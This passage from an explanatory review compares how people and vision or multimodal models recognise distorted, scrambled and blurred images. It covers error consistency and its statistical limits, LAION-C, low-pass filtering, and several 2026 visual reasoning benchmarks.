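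The result of a comparison can depend on which people are tested. On the edge drawings described earlier, a network that scored 90% would beat the average person but lose to the best one. Comparing the best of many networks with an average person favours the network. Huber and colleagues chose particularly robust networks, which makes the children's success more impressive, but they tested only three adults in each experiment.

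Comparing people with old networks creates the opposite bias. Wichmann and Geirhos counted 13 abstracts mentioning AlexNet at a 2022 vision science conference and only 5 mentioning transformers, although AlexNet was by then ten years old and far from the most robust network available. Outperforming AlexNet is therefore very weak evidence that people outperform machines in general.

The older results still have value despite these problems. People beat ImageNet-trained networks by wide margins on noise, even though several of the conditions put people at a disadvantage. The problems matter more when scores are close, or when someone treats a difference on one test as a difference in what people and networks can see.

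### Rotated and scrambled pictures

Human vision also has large weaknesses. Robert Yin showed in 1969 that people are much worse at recognising inverted faces than upright ones, even though turning a photograph upside down removes no information. People coped better than the networks of 2018 with rotated everyday objects, so their sensitivity to rotation depends on the task.

Some kinds of scrambling make images unrecognisable to people. Crowder and Malik (2022), in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, rearranged the pixels or blocks of CIFAR-100 images. People did better than three networks on every manipulation except one, which split the image into its three colours and laid out the pixels of each in a single line. People recognised none of these images, while a ResNet-50 with the V1 model recognised 60%.

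This comparison is weak. The only two human observers were Crowder and Malik themselves. They could take as long as they liked and chose from five options, while the networks had 100 classes. The experiment used only about five pictures, which reappeared with different manipulations, so the observers may have remembered some of them. The reported scores are also hard to reconcile. The network with the V1 model supposedly got 99.7% of all the unaltered test images right, but only 60% of the few that people saw.

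A follow-up with 32 people and larger photographs was more informative. This time everyone chose from the same ten classes. When each pixel had a 50% chance of moving to a random place, people got every picture right. When all the pixels moved, people did no better than guessing, but the networks kept roughly half of their original accuracy. The networks also did better than people when the researchers divided each photograph into squares and shuffled all the pixels within each square.

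A fully shuffled photograph keeps its colours but not their positions. A network could learn from such images that a lot of green makes a golf ball more likely, which would be enough to beat chance with ten classes. The researchers trained a separate copy of each network on every manipulation, using more than 9,000 images, whereas people had 11 practice pictures. The experiment therefore shows that networks can learn to use information that people don't normally use, much as the specialised networks of 2018 beat people on the distortions those networks had trained on. It doesn't show that networks are more robust to scrambling they have never trained on.

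The follow-up also found that the V1 model did not make a network behave more like people. The network with the V1 model was less accurate than the ordinary ResNets on average, and it failed almost completely when the researchers shuffled pixels within or between irregular regions of the image. People did very well when about half of the pixels moved within their own region, probably because the outlines of the regions remained visible.

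People also rated how sure they were of each answer. Across the manipulations, the correlation between their average confidence and their accuracy was above 0.98, compared with below 0.5 for the networks. So even when people couldn't recognize a scrambled image, they could generally tell that they were guessing.

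## Do current models match people, and do they make the same mistakes?

By 2021 the human lead on distorted images had begun to disappear. That year Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets came from the 2018 distortion experiments, and the other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and repainted photographs. Several people now saw the same images, so the researchers could compare errors image by image as well as overall accuracy. They published the images, the human answers from 85,120 trials and software for testing new models as the model-vs-human benchmark.

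Averaged over all 17 sets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a large margin. People, who again saw each picture only briefly, were still more accurate on just five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs.

Larger training sets helped more than new designs or new ways of training. Learning without labels made little difference. One such method, SimCLR, did unusually well on noise and low contrast, but networks trained with labels did just as well when their training photographs were altered the way SimCLR alters its own. The more adversarial training a network had, the worse it handled distortions.

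### LAION-C

Web-trained models have probably learned from noisy and blurred pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer measures how well they handle unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C, named after the LAION collection of web images, to test models on six highly artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web.

Two results suggest that the distortions in LAION-C are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C. First, models that did almost equally well on a sixteen-category version of ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C. This alone is weak evidence, because a distortion can be hard without being new. Second, LAION-C lies farther from the LAION images in the feature space of a CLIP model, at a distance of about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C.

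LAION-C has 273 photographs for each of sixteen categories, and every photograph appears with each distortion at five strengths. Nineteen students did 600 trials each. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The researchers tested 58 vision models, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models that can answer questions about pictures in words. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the five strengths, with the best person and the best listed model chosen separately for each distortion.

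| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |
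| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |

The best people and the best models were roughly equal on the first three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of vertical lines. On the other three, the best model was 18 to 41 percentage points ahead of the best person. GPT-4o beat the average person on four of the six. Older designs still did badly. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe averaged 19.9% over all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person.

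Comparing the best person with the best model somewhat favours the models. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best person for each distortion came from a group of about six, while the best model came from a much larger group. This difference in group size can't explain a 35-point lead on the checkerboard, but it makes the small differences on the first three distortions hard to interpret. The time limit may also have lowered the human scores.

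In the sticker test, stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that some models rely on the background that remains visible, so a model might label an image "boat" because it shows water. That would be useful, but it isn't the same as recognising the boat itself despite the stickers. Placing the objects on unrelated backgrounds before adding the stickers would show how much of the models' lead depends on the background.

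The models may also lead on covered objects because some of them learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The scores only partly support this explanation. BEiT-v2, a network that also learned this way, got 44% right on stickers but only 12% on geometric shapes, where guessing would give about 6%.

Since even the best models made many errors, Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images contained enough information to identify the objects. They further trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and it reached 90% to 98% on the other four distortions. So the objects in most of the images can, in principle, be identified. But the network may have learned patterns specific to these distortions, as the specialised networks of 2018 did, so it isn't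 fair to expect the same scores from a person or from a model that has never trained on these distortions.

### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different images. Error consistency measures how far they succeed and fail on the same ones, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and they are both right or both wrong on a share p_obs of the images, then

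$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here p_exp is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, error consistency is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25, and they share 8 of their 20 errors instead of the 4 expected by chance.

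Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give error consistency a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Two equally accurate observers would have an error consistency of 0.25 if one copied the other's answers on a quarter of the images and answered independently on the rest.

On the model-vs-human benchmark, the average error consistency between two people is 0.43. Between people and the most human-like of the standard image-text models, it is 0.28, even though the model is more accurate than they are. Models agree with one another much more closely. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and the quite different VGG-16, but only 0.44 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones. The training images therefore seem to affect a network's errors more than its design does, perhaps because networks trained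 on the same images learn the same shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models made more human-like errors on the five test sets where people outperformed the models, but not on the twelve where the best models outperformed people.

Part of this may come from the measure itself, because a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can go. Suppose a person gets 70% of the images right and a model gets 95%. Even if the person also fails on every image the model gets wrong, they agree on only 75% of the images. Chance agreement is 68%, so error consistency can't exceed (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. For a model that makes no mistakes, it is always 0.

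This also affects the LAION-C results. Li and colleagues found values between about 0 and 0.4, and concluded that the best models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But a model that is far more accurate than people on checkerboards will have a low value whatever method it uses. Also, no two students saw the same image, so the models' values can't be compared with agreement between people. The low values are consistent with models and people using different strategies, but don't prove that they do.

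### How certain are the rankings?

Researchers had usually published error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by drawing trials at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size. They recalculated the score for many such sets and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

The margins of error were wide. With 400 trials, the range for a single pair of observers covers about 0.2, roughly the difference between human–human and human–model agreement in the 2021 study. Averaging over many people and conditions makes the overall scores more precise. The main finding still held: people agree with one another more than any of the 52 models agrees with them. But no model could be reliably separated from its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to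 the brain and to behaviour, any of the top ten models could have been the second best.

The overall order is less fragile than this may suggest, since the resampled rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original. Large differences between models are probably meaningful, but differences of one or two hundredths aren't. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with distortions strong enough to keep accuracy near 75%, because nearly perfect observers make too few errors to compare.

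### Mild and severe distortions

An average over all distortions can hide differences between mild and severe ones. Xu and colleagues used their scale of human difficulty to sort the benchmark's conditions into four groups. People did about as well in the reference group as on unaltered photographs, moderately worse in the near group, and much worse in the far group. In the last group they were guessing, so the researchers left it out when ranking models.

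Xu and colleagues also measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so if a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a bottle, both responses count simply as errors. They then averaged the two measures and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

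Image-text models came closest to people under mild and severe distortions. Under mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortions, transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks and did about as well as image-text models. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

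Convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise, partly because their accuracy was low. Guessing produces error consistency near zero. Sorting images by how hard people find them doesn't make them equally hard for the models. The models also differed in their training, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from their architectures.

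People's wrong answers also had less in common under severe distortions than under mild ones. When distortions were mild, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong category, perhaps because something in the picture misled them all.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked at the direction of the confusions. If an observer calls 10% of cats "dog" but only 4% of dogs "cat", the asymmetry for that pair is 0.06. Using the 2018 distortion data, they compared how many pairs of categories were asymmetric and how large the asymmetry was:

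| Observers | Share of pairs with any asymmetry | Average size in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 0.042 |
| Networks | 54% | 0.141 |

People's confusions were slightly asymmetric across many pairs of categories, while networks gave the same few answers for many kinds of images, such as "bottle" for noisy images. Training on distorted images lowered an overall measure of asymmetry to the human level in some networks, but it didn't reproduce the human pattern. These networks still had fewer asymmetric pairs than people, and the asymmetries were now smaller too.

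The share of asymmetric pairs is a rough measure because it counts even tiny differences that could be due to chance. The difference in the size of the asymmetries is more convincing. Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 newer architectures, including vision transformers, and every family was still more asymmetric overall than people.

### Blurring the picture before the model sees it

Models and people may make different mistakes partly because people take in less fine detail than a network does, especially when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by blurring pictures before giving them to already trained models.

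They were following up a result about Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text and can also classify images. Imagen had the most human-like errors of any model at the time, with an error consistency of 0.31. An earlier study had suggested that learning to generate images might explain this, which would have supported theories that human vision also works by generating expectations of a scene. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

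Wolff and colleagues took a large open version of CLIP and either shrank its pictures in the same way or blurred them slightly:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

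Blurring the images closed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people without further training, and raised shape bias to the human level. Most other models also became more human-like, at least up to a certain amount of blur. So a model doesn't need to generate images to make errors like Imagen's, although generating them may still help a little.

The best blur was also close to what human eyesight would predict. Vision scientists measure how much contrast a person needs to detect stripes of different widths. A blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of stripes with frequency f by

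$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

In the benchmark, each picture covers 3 degrees of the visual field. The best blur had σ = 2.5 pixels, or about 0.033 degrees. It would preserve 58% of the contrast in stripes that repeat 5 times per degree, and 11% in stripes that repeat 10 times. Wolff and colleagues found that a blur of about this width also best matched human sensitivity during a 200-millisecond glimpse. When they filtered the pictures with the human sensitivity curve instead, CLIP's error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

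Part of the gain in error consistency may come from matching human accuracy. Blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, and the highest possible error consistency rises when accuracies match. This can't explain the whole gain, because Imagen was also about as accurate as people and its error consistency was only 0.31. A useful control would be to lower CLIP's accuracy by the same amount with a different distortion.

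The researchers also used a program to search for the filter that gave the most human-like errors. It found one that mainly kept coarse patterns, and error consistency rose to 0.38. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the program chose and scored the filter on the same images.

These results suggest that people and models differ partly because they receive different information, and that they differ less in how they use it than the earlier scores implied. The filter doesn't make the model more robust, since the model gets fewer images right with it. The results apply to short glimpses. With more time, people can move their eyes and pick up finer detail, so a different filter would probably fit better.

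Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest error consistency with people that any set of answers could reach on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is higher than the 0.43 between two people because the ideal answers can follow the majority on every image, while each real person makes some mistakes that others don't. As accuracy rises towards 100%, the highest possible error consistency falls to 0, so researchers have to choose between perfect accuracy and human-like errors.

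### Multimodal models in late 2026

Few studies have compared the latest multimodal models with people on distorted photographs. One that has, *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), tested 14 models on blurred photographs from the model-vs-human benchmark. Blur lowered every model's accuracy, and seven models, including the three frontier models (versions of Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT Sol), lost as much accuracy as people did. These models seem to be about as sensitive to blur as people are, and to lack the large lead over people that vision models had on some LAION-C distortions.

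*DistortBench* (2026) instead tested whether people and models could identify the distortion applied to a picture. Three people always identified ordinary blur and rotation, but recognised white noise in only 6 of 16 cases. The order of difficulty was markedly different for the models. The individual human scores are very rough because there were so few pictures of each kind.

Other recent tests use clear pictures but require more than naming an object. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking repeatedly, such as counting separate regions or following a path. The best of six models available in mid-2026, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores are out of date.

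The newer models are better but still uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about 21 basic visual abilities. For 16% of the questions, none of the eight models tested gave a correct answer in three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first or tied for first in 14 of the 21 abilities, but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, more than half of them about images. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four variants, which differ in names, layout or other details but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

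The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times in a row. If it gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each variant gets a value of 1 for six correct answers and 1/3 for five. The score for a group is the product of the values for its four variants, so one wrong answer in an otherwise perfect group cuts the score from 1 to 1/3. The table compares this consistency score with ordinary accuracy for five of the models.

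| Model | Accuracy on a single try | Consistency, all questions | Consistency, mathematics and rule-following | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

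GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it failed repeatedly. It got all 16 attempts right for 92.4% of the groups. If each attempt had failed independently 2.2% of the time, that figure would have been only about 70%. Different models also often had trouble with the same questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no errors.

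Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to sort the wrong answers, and it attributed about 73% of them to mistakes in seeing. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A second AI model gave nearly the same total. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive judgements about scenes, and perception caused 53% of the failures on its tasks. When five or more models failed on a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

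More time to reason helped much less with vision than with other tasks. With a larger reasoning budget, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If a model has missed a mug partly hidden behind another, reasoning about its count won't correct the error.

People were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, while the order was reversed for the models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Questions that all four human testers answered correctly were no easier for the models than questions that one of them got wrong.

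The selection of questions probably exaggerates this contrast. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and for the final test they kept only groups in which at least three of four people had solved the original question. Even so, people got 90.8% of those original questions right, below the single-try accuracy of the best models on the whole test.

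The variants also don't test robustness to distortion, since they change a picture's content or layout without degrading the image. The consistency scores have no human equivalent, because each person answered only the original question from a group, and answered it once.
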